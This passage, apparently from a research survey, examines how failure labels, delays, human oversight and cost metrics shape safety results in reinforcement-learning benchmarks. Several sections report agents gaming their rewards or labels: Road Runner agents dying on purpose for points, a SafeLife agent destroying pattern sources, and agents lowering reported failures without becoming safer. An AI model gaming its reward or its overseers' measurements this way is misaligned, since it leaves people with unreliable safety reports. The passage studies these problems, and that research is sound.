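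One newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram object, so a torso brushing against a railing ends the episode just as a full-speed crash does. The threshold is reasonable for discouraging the robot from touching anything with its torso while it learns. It would be a poor basis for counting catastrophes, because every contact would count equally, whatever its force.

Such a count can also make the less dangerous of two robots look worse. Suppose that in a thousand episodes each, one robot brushes against railings ten times and another crashes into people twice. The first has five times as many recorded failures.

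### When a crude label is good enough

A researcher could reply that a benchmark only has to rank the algorithms correctly, not measure real harm, and that a crude label may be accurate enough for that. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) offers mathematical support for this view, although it concerns a different kind of test. It studies how to find the better of two classifiers, programs that sort items into two categories, when some of the test labels are wrong.

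Suppose each answer in a test's answer key is right with probability *a*, greater than one half, and errors in the key are unrelated to the classifiers' errors. The expected gap between the two classifiers' measured accuracies is then the true gap multiplied by 2*a* − 1. If the classifiers are 81% and 80% accurate and 80% of the key is right, the expected gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.6. The better classifier still scores higher on average, so a large enough test will identify it.

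Dorner and Hardt also prove that, for a large enough fixed budget, collecting one unreliable label for each of many items is better than collecting several for each of a few. This favours automatic labels, which a simulator can produce in large numbers, over careful judgements of a small sample.

The same reasoning carries over to the earlier formula for the share of marked episodes, *q* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the rate of real harm, and *m* and *f* are the label's rates of missed failures and false alarms. If two agents have the same *m* and the same *f*, then

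$$q_1 - q_2 = (p_1 - p_2)(1 - m - f).$$

As long as *m* and *f* add up to less than 1, the agent that causes harm less often also has fewer marked episodes. For example, if agent A causes harm in 1% of its episodes and agent B in 2%, a label that misses 20% of harmful episodes and marks 5% of harmless ones will mark 5.75% of A's episodes and 6.5% of B's. Both figures are far above the true rates, but the agents are still in the correct order.

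The order depends on the two agents having similar label errors. If A also leaps often, so that the label marks 7% of its harmless episodes instead of 5%, its total rises to about 7.7% and it appears more dangerous than the other agent. Collecting more episodes would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Dorner and Hardt reach a similar conclusion for classifiers. Their result holds under many kinds of correlated errors but can fail when the errors systematically favour the worse classifier.

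Similar errors are plausible when the agents behave in much the same way, for instance when they are two versions of one algorithm that use the label identically. They are much less plausible when one agent is trained to avoid the label and the other is not, which is the comparison safety papers usually make. The first agent has learned to avoid whatever the label marks, including harmless events, so its *f* falls. It may also shift towards harm that the label does not mark, which raises its *m*. Both changes lower its reported failure rate without making it any safer. For example, the SafeLife agent that destroyed the sources of yellow patterns prevented changes that the penalty would have counted, but it still damaged the level.

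Researchers could check for this by watching a random sample of marked and unmarked episodes from each agent and estimating *m* and *f* separately for each agent. They would need to watch more unmarked episodes than marked ones, because harmful episodes are usually rare among the unmarked ones.

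## Does the label arrive while the failure can still be avoided?

A life counter or termination rule marks when a failure happens, but the decisive error may have occurred hundreds of steps earlier. An agent that learns from the label has to connect the failure to that error, which is harder when the delay is long.

### The point of no return

Thomas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car approaching a pedestrian. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second every second. It needs three seconds and 22.5 metres to stop. If it starts braking 20 metres away, it hits the pedestrian two seconds later at 5 metres per second. A collision label stays 0 throughout those two seconds, even though the driver can no longer prevent the crash.

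Their definitions separate three kinds of state:

- A safety violation is a state that the designer has listed as unsafe.
- An irrecoverable state is not on the list, but every sequence of actions from it leads to a violation.
- A safe state is neither of these.

The designer only has to list the violations. Identifying the irrecoverable states requires knowing how the car moves, which the agent usually has to learn.

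Control theorists call a state unviable if it lies outside the viability kernel, the set of states from which a system can avoid failure forever. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) calls such states "unrecoverable" and points out that a signal about the current state alone cannot keep an agent safe, because the agent must also have a safe action left at every later step.

### How large the penalty must be

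A large enough penalty for violations can also teach an agent to avoid irrecoverable states. Thomas and colleagues calculate how large the penalty must be, assuming that a violation follows any irrecoverable state within *H* steps, whatever the agent does. For the car, *H* is 30 steps of a tenth of a second, the three seconds it takes to stop.

They then treat a violation as permanent and charge a cost *C* at every step from then on. If ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, an agent that enters an irrecoverable state can collect at most $r_{\max}$ for *H* steps before the charges begin. From then on, it is worse off by $r_{\max} + C$ at every step than an agent that earned $r_{\max}$ forever, so its discounted total cannot exceed

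$$\frac{r_{\max} - \gamma^H (r_{\max} + C)}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that stays safe forever earns at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe choice is therefore always better if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

The table gives the smallest sufficient *C* for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The last column gives the equivalent single penalty at the moment of the violation, $C/(1-\gamma)$.

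| Longest delay *H* | Cost *C* per step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 steps | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 steps | 151 | 15,100 |

The required penalty grows so fast because a penalty 500 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its size, while the agent receives the rewards along the way much sooner. The condition compares the highest possible reward on a doomed path with the lowest possible reward on a safe one, so a smaller penalty may be enough when safe behaviour also earns high rewards.

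The usual survival bonus of 1 per step acts like a cost of *C* = 1. If the other rewards lay between 0 and 1, the bonus would be enough to prevent failures with delays of up to 68 steps, but it would not be guaranteed to prevent slower ones.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar result by a separate route. It proves that if the delay has an upper limit, some finite penalty makes the best policy safe, and that this policy earns as much as any safe policy can. The penalty needed grows exponentially with the ratio of the delay to the agent's time horizon, which depends on the discount factor, so a more far-sighted agent needs a much smaller penalty. With a discount factor of 0.999 instead of 0.99, the formula above gives a *C* of only 0.65 for a delay of 500 steps.

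Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can hinder exploration and cause numerical problems, even though in theory any penalty above the threshold is harmless. Their guarantee also holds only when the risk limit is zero. When the designer allows some risk, as most CMDP benchmarks do, the right penalty can make safe and unsafe actions equally attractive, so the agent may choose either.

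*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that an earlier warning would reduce the penalty needed. If a label arrived 100 steps after the point of no return instead of 500, the required penalty *C* would fall from 151 to 1.73. Lipton and colleagues' fear radius gives an earlier warning by marking the last few states before a catastrophe, but the designer has to guess how many to mark.

### When the assumptions fail

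Thomas and colleagues set *H* to 10 for both the penalty formula and the prediction length, after finding that 5 worked slightly less well. Ten steps last half a second for the Half Cheetah. Ideally, *H* should exceed the true delay, but errors accumulate in longer predictions. If the true delay were 100 steps, a penalty calculated for 10 would be about a sixteenth of what the condition requires.

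The bounded delay is plausible for many physical dangers. *RECREG*, a recent shielding method, makes a similar assumption and gives as examples a car that can no longer stop in time and a submarine that will run out of oxygen. The assumption excludes failures that are certain but may take arbitrarily long to happen.

The proof by Thomas and colleagues also assumes a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. An appendix outlines an extension to random outcomes, in which an action counts as irrecoverable if the probability of a violation is at least *p* even under the best policy. The delay assumption is then that the violation comes within *H* steps with probability at least *q*. The resulting formula gives a usable penalty only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than *p*. Thomas and colleagues note that *q* cannot be greater than *p*, so no penalty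 meets the condition.

Discounting causes this. Suppose *p* is 10%. An action with a 9.9% risk of an immediate crash counts as safe, and one with a 10% risk of a crash ten steps later does not. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delayed risk is equivalent to an immediate risk of about 9%, so the agent prefers the unsafe action, and a larger penalty strengthens that preference.

A clear gap in risk between safe and irrecoverable actions would solve the problem, although "safe" actions could still carry some risk. If safe actions had a risk of at most 1%, and irrecoverable ones led to a violation within ten steps at least 90% of the time, the same calculation would require a *C* of about 0.23, roughly twice the deterministic figure.

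Random disturbances can also make it impossible to guarantee safety indefinitely. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows disturbances of any size, so it defines a viable state as one from which some policy can probably avoid failure for a fixed number of steps. This definition does not cover failures that take longer to develop.

### Shallow failures and the bounded-prescience shield

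Atari games contain both fast and slow failures. Giacobbe and Kroening call a safety property "shallow" if an agent that violates it could always have stayed safe by acting differently in the last ten frames, or about a sixth of a second. Overheating the gun in Assault and stepping off the court in Double Dunk are both shallow failures. In Double Dunk, for example, the player can stay on the court by turning back a few frames earlier. Missing every pin in Bowling is not shallow, because the throw that causes the miss happens hundreds of frames earlier.

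A shield is a component that checks an agent's proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to an unsafe state. Giacobbe and Kroening's bounded-prescience shield does this by trying out possible futures in the game's emulator, up to a fixed number of steps called the bound:

1. The shield simulates the agent's preferred action, followed by the agent's own later choices.
2. If no unsafe state appears within the bound, the agent takes the action in the real game.
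3. Otherwise, the shield goes back and tries other actions until it finds a path that stays safe up to the bound.
4. The agent takes its most preferred action that begins such a path. If there is none, its original choice goes ahead.

The researchers added a shield with a bound of 5 to two trained agents, DQN and IQN, without further training. Both then satisfied the shallow properties in every run. The shield also fixed some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs. But it made no difference to the 26 properties that DQN had violated in every run, or to the 21 that IQN had.

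The shield has no effect on slow failures, such as a miss in Bowling. While the player is aiming, every five-step future looks safe because the ball cannot reach the pins that soon. By the time a miss is within five steps, the ball is already on its way and no alternative action is safe, so the shield lets the original action through.

A longer bound would help, but the number of paths to check grows exponentially with the bound. With *n* actions available at each step and a bound of *H*, there are up to $n^H$ paths. Atari games have up to 18 actions, which makes about 1.9 million paths for a bound of 5 and 3.6 trillion for a bound of 10. A bound of several hundred, as Bowling requires, is infeasible. The search is usually much shorter, because the agent's own path is safe at most steps and the shield stores the unsafe paths it has already found. It is longest when no safe path exists, since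 the shield then has to rule out every alternative.

The method also needs an emulator that can simulate the future exactly, which a real robot lacks. Later shields use learned models instead. *Latent shielding* simulates a simplified version of the game and looks 15 steps ahead. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which describes latent shielding as its closest predecessor, adds safety critics that estimate the danger beyond the end of each simulated path. This gives earlier warning without a longer simulation, but makes the warning depend on the critics' accuracy.

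*RECREG* tested a slower kind of failure in Seaquest. One of its rules requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. If the submarine needs 31 steps to surface from where it picks up the diver, the violation is certain at pickup, but the label does not appear until the deadline passes. Under this rule, *RECREG* earned more reward than the methods it was compared with and had a low violation rate. The 30-step delay is three times as long as the delay Thomas and colleagues allowed for, but far shorter than the delay in Bowling.

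### Learning whether the agent can still get back

Another approach is to estimate recoverability itself. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together, a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that tries to return the robot to its starting position. Before the robot takes an action the forward policy proposes, the method checks the reset policy's estimated value for that action. If the value is below a threshold, the method rejects the action and the reset policy takes over, which Eysenbach and colleagues call an early abort.

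When a successful return earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, this value is the probability that the robot will get back. It can therefore fall well before any visible failure. A robot running towards a cliff, for example, could abort while it still has room to stop.

If the reset policy fails a set number of times, the method triggers a "hard reset", in which a person would have to put the robot back. On a task where an arm pushes a puck, agents trained this way eventually earned the same reward as ordinary agents and needed half as many hard resets. For a simulated cheetah running on a 14-metre cliff, they needed about a tenth as many and earned substantially more reward. The tasks did not end when the robot entered an irreversible state, so the ordinary agent spent time in states where it could learn little.

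The number of hard resets is still a proxy, because a reset policy that has not learned enough may fail even when return is possible. The method treats all hard resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach. It also does not remove the need for early failures, since an agent must usually reach a dangerous state, or a similar one, before it can learn to avoid that state.

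### Dead-ends and hospital data

*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studies dead-ends, states from which every possible course of action leads to an undesired ending. The agent continues to act after entering a dead-end, sometimes for a long time. In their slides, Fatemi and colleagues assume that the environment signals the undesired ending when it happens, but not when the agent enters the dead-end.

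Their remedy is a second value function, separate from the task reward. It gives −1 for an undesired ending and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The best achievable value of an action, $Q_D(s,a)$, then lies between −1 and 0, and $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the lowest possible probability that the action ends badly. In a dead-end, every action has the value −1. The method limits how often the agent may choose each action:

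$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a).$$

For example, if an action leads to a bad ending at least 80% of the time, the agent is allowed to choose it at most 20% of the time. Without discounting, a bad ending counts as much after 500 steps as after five, so the penalty no longer grows exponentially. *RECREG* similarly trains its backup policy with the same total cost for every violation, whenever it occurs. The agent must still learn from a signal that arrives late, which may take many examples.

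*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to hospital records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 died. The records combine measurements into four-hour steps and describe treatment as one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. One network learned from a reward of −1 for death, and another from a reward of +1 for discharge. Neither was trained on a label for when a patient's condition became hopeless.

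The researchers raised a red flag when the networks' estimates for a typical treatment crossed set thresholds. They report that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours before the recorded death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. But if these rates applied to all 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors in the test group, about eight flags would be correct and five would be false.

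A red flag also does not prove that death was unavoidable. The first network's threshold was −0.25, which corresponds to an estimated 25% chance of death. Of 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag, 77 survived, though this analysis included flags from a looser "yellow" threshold. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating even red flags as exact dead-ends. The results are better evidence that the networks can detect rising danger than that they can identify when death becomes unavoidable.

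Even death is an imprecise label in these records. The death label marks the last entry for each patient who died, which may come hours or days before biological death. That entry may record when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. In such cases, the label partly reflects a decision about care, so a network trained on it may learn to predict when doctors stopped treatment as well as when treatment could no longer help.

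### What the delay means for benchmarks

A benchmark made up only of failures that an agent can avoid at the last moment favours methods that look a few steps ahead. A five-step search avoids every failure on the shallow Atari properties, but it cannot prevent a bad throw in Bowling. An average over both kinds of failure mostly reflects how many of each the designers included. Saunders and colleagues also chose catastrophes that an agent can avoid locally, so their results provide little evidence about failures that take long-term planning to avoid.

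Time limits can hide slow failures. If a fatal error takes 500 steps to produce a violation and each episode lasts 1,000 steps, the label misses every such error in the second half of the episode. An agent that merely delayed its violations until after the time limit would appear safer.

In a simulator that can save and restore its state, designers could estimate the delay between a failure becoming unavoidable and the label appearing. After each failure, they could restart from 1, 10, 100 and 500 steps earlier and run a controller trained only to prevent that failure. If the controller succeeded from 100 steps back but not from 10, the failure was still avoidable 100 steps before the label appeared. The unsuccessful run would be weaker evidence that the failure was unavoidable by step 10, because a better controller might have succeeded. Reporting failure rates separately for short and long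 delays would show whether a method can prevent failures with long delays or only those with short ones.

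## Do labels given by people work better?

A person watching an agent can mark an action as dangerous before it causes a failure, which a life counter cannot do. People can also recognize harms that no written rule covers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) argues that writing constraints to cover every safety requirement takes too much work, even with dedicated engineering. But labeling also takes a lot of people's time, and people make mistakes and disagree.

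### Blocking dangerous actions in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues tried to train agents that would never cause a catastrophe, even while learning. For each of three Atari games, they chose one event to count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up | No catastrophes |
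| Space Invaders | The player shoots the defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player dies on Level 1 | Another choice by the agent | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

They chose only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the agent can still prevent at the last moment, as it can with the shallow failures in other Atari games. In Pong, for example, the agent can move the paddle up just before the paddle enters the forbidden zone, but it often cannot save a point it is about to lose. So the person only has to see that a catastrophe is imminent and needs no skill at the game.

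The method had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher blocked it and sent a safe one instead, and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold to let through as few catastrophes as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
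3. The Blocker replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Blocker for Pong also worked on agents it was not trained with, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

Saunders and colleagues also tested agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked after the person stopped watching. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was more than the agent could earn in an episode, yet the catastrophes never stopped. The Pong agent under the Blocker's supervision still attempted a catastrophe in about 1.2% of episodes. When the researchers switched off learning, the rate fell to 0.3%, and when they also removed the randomness from the agent's choices, it fell to zero. Removing the randomness alone did not help. This suggests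 that the main cause was forgetting, which intrinsic fear was meant to correct.

In all three games, a short program could probably have detected the event chosen as the catastrophe from the screen or the life counter. The experiment therefore shows how well a classifier can imitate people's warnings, but doesn't test whether people notice harms that a program would miss.

### When dying earns points

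Road Runner was the hardest of the three games partly because its score rewards some deaths. If the player dies at the right moment on Level 1, the game repeats part of that level. An agent can earn more points there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master, so agents learn to die on purpose. This is known as the score exploit. A human player would not get stuck this way, because the later levels are worth reaching.

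In Road Runner, the game's reward conflicts with the death label, because an agent may die more often as it gets better at collecting points. The mechanism is clear in this game, whereas Lipton and colleagues could only guess that their Seaquest agents traded lives for points.

Because of this conflict, any fatal move that the Blocker fails to recognize can earn the agent more reward, and the agent will then repeat it. The first version of the Blocker missed deaths that looked unlike its training examples, and the agent died about once every 500 frames (0.002 deaths per frame).

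### Twenty minutes of corrections

Saunders and colleagues then looked for mistakes in their own labels for the 20,000 frames on which they had trained the Blocker. They spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, to one death every 10,000 frames.

This is direct evidence that label quality matters, because the corrections changed the labels but not the method. Retraining a network can change its behaviour by chance, and the result comes from one game, but a factor of 20 is a large difference.

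A few labeling mistakes can do so much damage because catastrophes are rare in the data. In Pong, about one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, so 20,000 frames would contain about 120. If the person labeling them had missed 12, only 0.06% of all labels would be wrong, but the classifier would have been trained to treat a tenth of the catastrophes as safe.

The researchers found mistakes by reviewing episodes and by looking at frames where the classifier's label differed from the person's. The second method takes little work because they only have to check a small number of suspicious labels.

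### What a person's time costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time *C* that a person must spend labelling as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time per label, *ρ* the number of observations per catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. In Pong, a label took 0.8 seconds, *ρ* was 166 and $N_{\text{cat}}$ was 120, which gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

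The ratio was this low only because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, *ρ* rose to about 100,000, so labelling takes longer as agents become safer. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent this careful would have taken the person about 110 days of continuous work, or two weeks at a tenth of a second per label, which the researchers treat as the limit of human speed.

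Blocking can also keep the person from seeing enough examples to label. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left of the screen. After the person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples would take 70 hours of labelling, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

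Labelling harder games would take far longer. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a large building, an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that the labelling would take a year or more.

Because of the labour involved, some of the same researchers had already used a program in place of a person in an earlier study, *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Suppose a person's estimate of the value of every action is off by at most *β*, and the person blocks each action whose estimated value is more than 2*β* below the best estimate. The researchers proved that this rule never blocks the best action and never allows an action more than 4*β* worse than the best. In one of their examples, stepping into lava loses 200 points and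 reaching the goal earns 1. A person whose estimates were off by as much as 40 points would still block every step into the lava.

The result is reassuring about imprecise judgement, but it does not cover lapses of attention, which can make an estimate wrong by any amount. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) lists fatigue, slow reactions and cost as reasons why constant human supervision limits the training of real robots.

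### Learning from decisions to stop

A passenger who tells a self-driving car to pull over provides a label without having to judge every action. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, developed a way to learn from such stops. They assume that each action has a hidden cost and that the observer becomes more likely to stop the agent as costs accumulate:

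$$P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C-b)}},$$

where *C* is the total recent cost and *b* measures the observer's tolerance. In one experiment, an agent drove along a simulated five-lane road, each coin it collected had a cost of 1, and *b* was 6. The formula gives the chance of a stop at each decision as 0.25% with no recent coins, 4.7% with three and 50% with six.

A stop can therefore interrupt good driving, either by chance or because of coins the agent collected earlier. An agent that never touches a coin still has about a 22% chance of a stop within 100 decisions. A label that marked only the last action before the stop would often mark the wrong one.

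To avoid this, the method trains neural networks to assign a cost to each action so that the total costs explain both when the observer stopped the agent and when the observer did not. The costs are hard to learn if the observer stops it almost immediately or almost never, because an extra mistake then barely changes the probability of a stop.

The researchers also had five people watch recordings of agents with varying skill. These supervisors were told to stop any agent whose driving caused "continual discomfort", a deliberately vague instruction. They made 512 stops, many of them when the car switched lanes back and forth for no apparent reason. The researchers then trained a model on these stops and used it in place of the supervisors in the experiment.

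| Agent | Average reward with simulated human stops |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 4.9 |
| Ordinary agent with a fixed penalty for each stop | 7.4 |
| New method | 8.3 |
| New method with a penalty based on the estimated costs | 11.8 |

Each figure is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.7, so the gap between 7.4 and 8.3 could be due to chance, but the last result is clearer. Agents earned rewards for overtaking until the supervisor stopped the car, so the rewards partly measure how long each agent kept driving, but they do not measure accidents.

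Discomfort is also much milder than catastrophe, and people stop or correct robots for many reasons. *UniIntervene* (2026), which describes a system that learns when to intervene in the training of real robots, suggests that the main problem in such training is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. A researcher who counted every intervention as a catastrophe would include many cases in which the robot was only wasting time.

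The timing of stops is unreliable too. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at manipulation tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. More than half of the interventions differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds. These figures understate the operators' inconsistency, because after the first viewing they had seen how each video ended.

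Methods that learn from interventions often penalize the step just before the person takes over. If the person reacts a second late, the penalty falls a second after the mistake. Zhang and colleagues' method uses the same penalty but learns the range of outcomes that may follow an action instead of only the average. During training, it samples several actions and chooses the one whose bad outcomes are least severe. Its success rate was 22% higher than that of RLIF, an earlier method that treats every intervention as a precise label.

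### Labels for whole stretches of behaviour

Judging a whole segment of behaviour once takes less effort than judging each step in it. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask an evaluator to mark a segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. Every state in the segment then receives the segment's label. The method classifies a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

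Giving every state the label of its segment produces false alarms. Suppose each segment is a whole episode and 70% of episodes contain an unsafe moment. Every episode includes the starting position, so 70% of its labels are "unsafe" and the method treats it as dangerous. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe state never appears in a segment labelled safe. With enough correct feedback, the method can overestimate the danger but not underestimate it.

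In seven of 11 test environments, agents trained with the learned costs came within about 80% of the performance of the best agent trained with the true cost. The method collected feedback only on unfamiliar behaviour, which took about 1,950 queries on average in one comparison. However, the evaluator was a script that read the benchmark's own cost function and never made a mistake. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is noisier. A person who overlooked an unsafe moment would label a segment safe when it contained an unsafe state, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

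### Asking people for their reasons

People also commonly give feedback by choosing which of two short clips they prefer. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that such preferences mix several aims, while many earlier methods need separate information about the task and about safety. For example, someone may prefer one clip of a car because the car is faster or because it is more cautious, and the label is the same in either case.

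Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested whether asking people for the reason behind a preference helps. Their agent drove a simulated racing car, and driving onto the grass counted as unsafe. A person first judged whether each of two clips was safe, and chose between them only if both were. If exactly one clip was safe, the training label gave it full preference, a value of 1, compared with 0.75 for the preferred clip when both were safe.

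Training on preferences alone taught the car to drive well but had no clear effect on how often it touched the grass. When justifications were added, the car slowed down for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass, but it also earned less reward. Asking for justifications increased the average time per query only slightly, from 7.1 to 7.9 seconds.

A second person answered the same 600 queries, which makes it possible to see where people's labels differ.

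| Kind of query | Both answered and agreed | Both answered and disagreed | Only one answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one clip unsafe | 287 | 6 | 32 |
| Both clips safe | 75 | 22 | 6 |

Both people skipped the other 172 queries. When both answered, they disagreed on 2% of the safety-critical queries and 23% of the rest. The 2% makes their agreement look stronger than it was, because at least one person skipped 35% of all queries. Some of the skipped clips contained visual errors, but others were ambiguous, and safety labels have to cover ambiguous cases too.

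Errors on safety-critical queries also do the most harm. When Kazantzidis and colleagues changed 60% of the answers to queries that weren't safety-critical, the car still stayed mostly off the grass. When they made safety-critical answers wrong, the method held up somewhat at error rates up to 10% but broke down above 15%.

The small differences between the two people also affected how the car drove. The second person more often labeled driving at the edge of the road as safe, and the car trained on those labels drove closer to it. Neither person's labels could show how serious a violation was, because two unsafe clips counted as equally bad even if one car only brushed the grass and the other drove across it.

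In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the person also named the most serious danger in each pair of clips, and the researchers chose how much weight to give each kind of danger. When they gave grass slightly more weight than potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Reversing the weights had the opposite effect. Labels that name the danger let designers make this choice openly instead of leaving it implicit in a single count of failures.

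### Creating dangerous examples on purpose

Kazantzidis and colleagues also got around the shortage of catastrophes that makes labelling so slow. They trained a simulator on recorded drives, and a person then drove in it for about five minutes, deliberately visiting unsafe states. Of the 600 queries, 325 involved at least one unsafe clip, or one in 1.8, compared with one observation in 166 for the Pong agent and one in 100,000 once it had become careful. At 7.9 seconds per query, the labelling-time formula gives about half an hour to collect 120 safety-critical queries.

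The saving depends on a simulator that can represent the danger. The researchers built theirs from 600 recorded drives, some of which included unsafe driving. For a real vehicle, they suggest using past failures or controlled tests, such as stopping gently against foam barriers. The person's examples may also differ from the failures that an agent later discovers, which was the weakness of the first Blocker in Road Runner.

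## Do safety rankings change with the label and the way it is counted?

Two laboratories that agree on what a failure is can still rank the same agents differently. One may divide failures by games played and the other by time, or one may count only deaths while the other adds up every kind of violation.

### A worked example

As with Seaquest, deaths per finished game are a poor measure of safety. If a game ends after three lost lives, every agent has three deaths per game.

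In this invented example, two agents each play for 96,000 frames. Agent A dies 120 times and breaks a second safety rule, such as a ban on hitting bystanders, 60 times. Agent B dies 30 times and breaks the second rule 300 times.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games finished | 40 | 10 | |
| Deaths per game | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Deaths per 1,000 frames | 1.25 | 0.31 | B |
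| Breaches of the second rule per 1,000 frames | 0.63 | 3.13 | A |
| All violations per 1,000 frames | 1.88 | 3.44 | A |

The last row is a plain sum of violations, which implicitly counts a death and a breach of the second rule as equally bad. If a death is instead as bad as *w* breaches, A's total is 120*w* + 60 and B's is 30*w* + 300. The totals are equal when *w* is about 2.7, so anyone who considers a death three times as bad as a breach should prefer B.

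The comparison also depends on whether the length of the test is set in frames or games. If both agents played 40 games instead of 96,000 frames, B would play four times as long as A. It would die 120 times, the same as A, and break the second rule 1,200 times. It would then have 20 times as many breaches as A, instead of five times as many.

### A cost for every unsafe step

Robot benchmarks mostly avoid counting per game by recording a cost at each step. In Safety Gym, the benchmark by Ray and colleagues, a robot moves through an arena to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Five kinds of object can make a step unsafe:

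- Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter.
- Vases are fragile blocks that it should not touch or move.
- Pillars are fixed obstacles that it should not touch.
- Buttons have a cost if the robot presses the wrong one.
- Gremlins are moving objects that it should not touch.

By default, the benchmark assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and 0 to any other step. It combines all five kinds of unsafe event into one signal capped at 1 per step, so a robot that hits a vase while standing in a hazard receives the same cost as it would for either event alone.

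The label also changes between difficulty levels. Level 1 of the goal task includes a vase that the robot can hit without adding to the cost signal, but hitting a vase in Level 2 adds 1. A robot that hit the vase in every episode could therefore have a perfect safety record on Level 1.

Ray and colleagues report the average reward per episode, the average total cost per episode, and the cost rate over all of training. They rank every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it. Among agents within the limit, one ranks above another if it does better on either reward or cost rate and at least as well on the other measure.

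Their own results contain a small reversal. They scaled each measure so that PPO, a standard algorithm that ignored the costs, scored 1. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian adjusted a penalty during training to keep costs near the limit.

| Measure, averaged over 18 tasks | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Cost above the limit at the end of training | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Cost rate over the whole of training | 0.245 | 0.265 |

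TRPO-Lagrangian looks safer in the first row and PPO-Lagrangian in the second, but with only three runs per task, chance could explain differences this small. Still, the cost rate matters most for a robot that learns in the real world, and the final cost for one that trains in a simulator before deployment.

Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate by arguing that equal total costs usually mean equal risk. They admit that a steady training run can have the same cost rate as one that swings between very safe and very unsafe behaviour. A dangerous start also raises the rate less when the run is long.

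Safety-Gymnasium is the successor to Safety Gym. Its costs also cover leaving a permitted area and exceeding a speed limit, and their scale depends on the task, according to *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025).

### What a cost of 25 can buy

In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues use five types of constraint:

| Constraint | When the robot incurs a cost |
|---|---|
| Hazard | It hits a solid obstacle, or enters a danger zone, where the cost usually grows with depth |
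| Velocity | It exceeds a speed limit |
| Height | It rises above a set height, with a cost that grows with the excess |
| Contact | A restricted limb touches the ground |
| Boundary | It leaves the permitted area |

A policy counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25, whatever the constraint. But a cost of 25 does not represent the same behaviour in every task. In the Pathway task, a foot at the centre of a danger zone adds four times as much cost as one halfway to the edge. If each step at the centre added 1, the walker could spend 25 steps there or 100 steps at the halfway point before it reached the limit.

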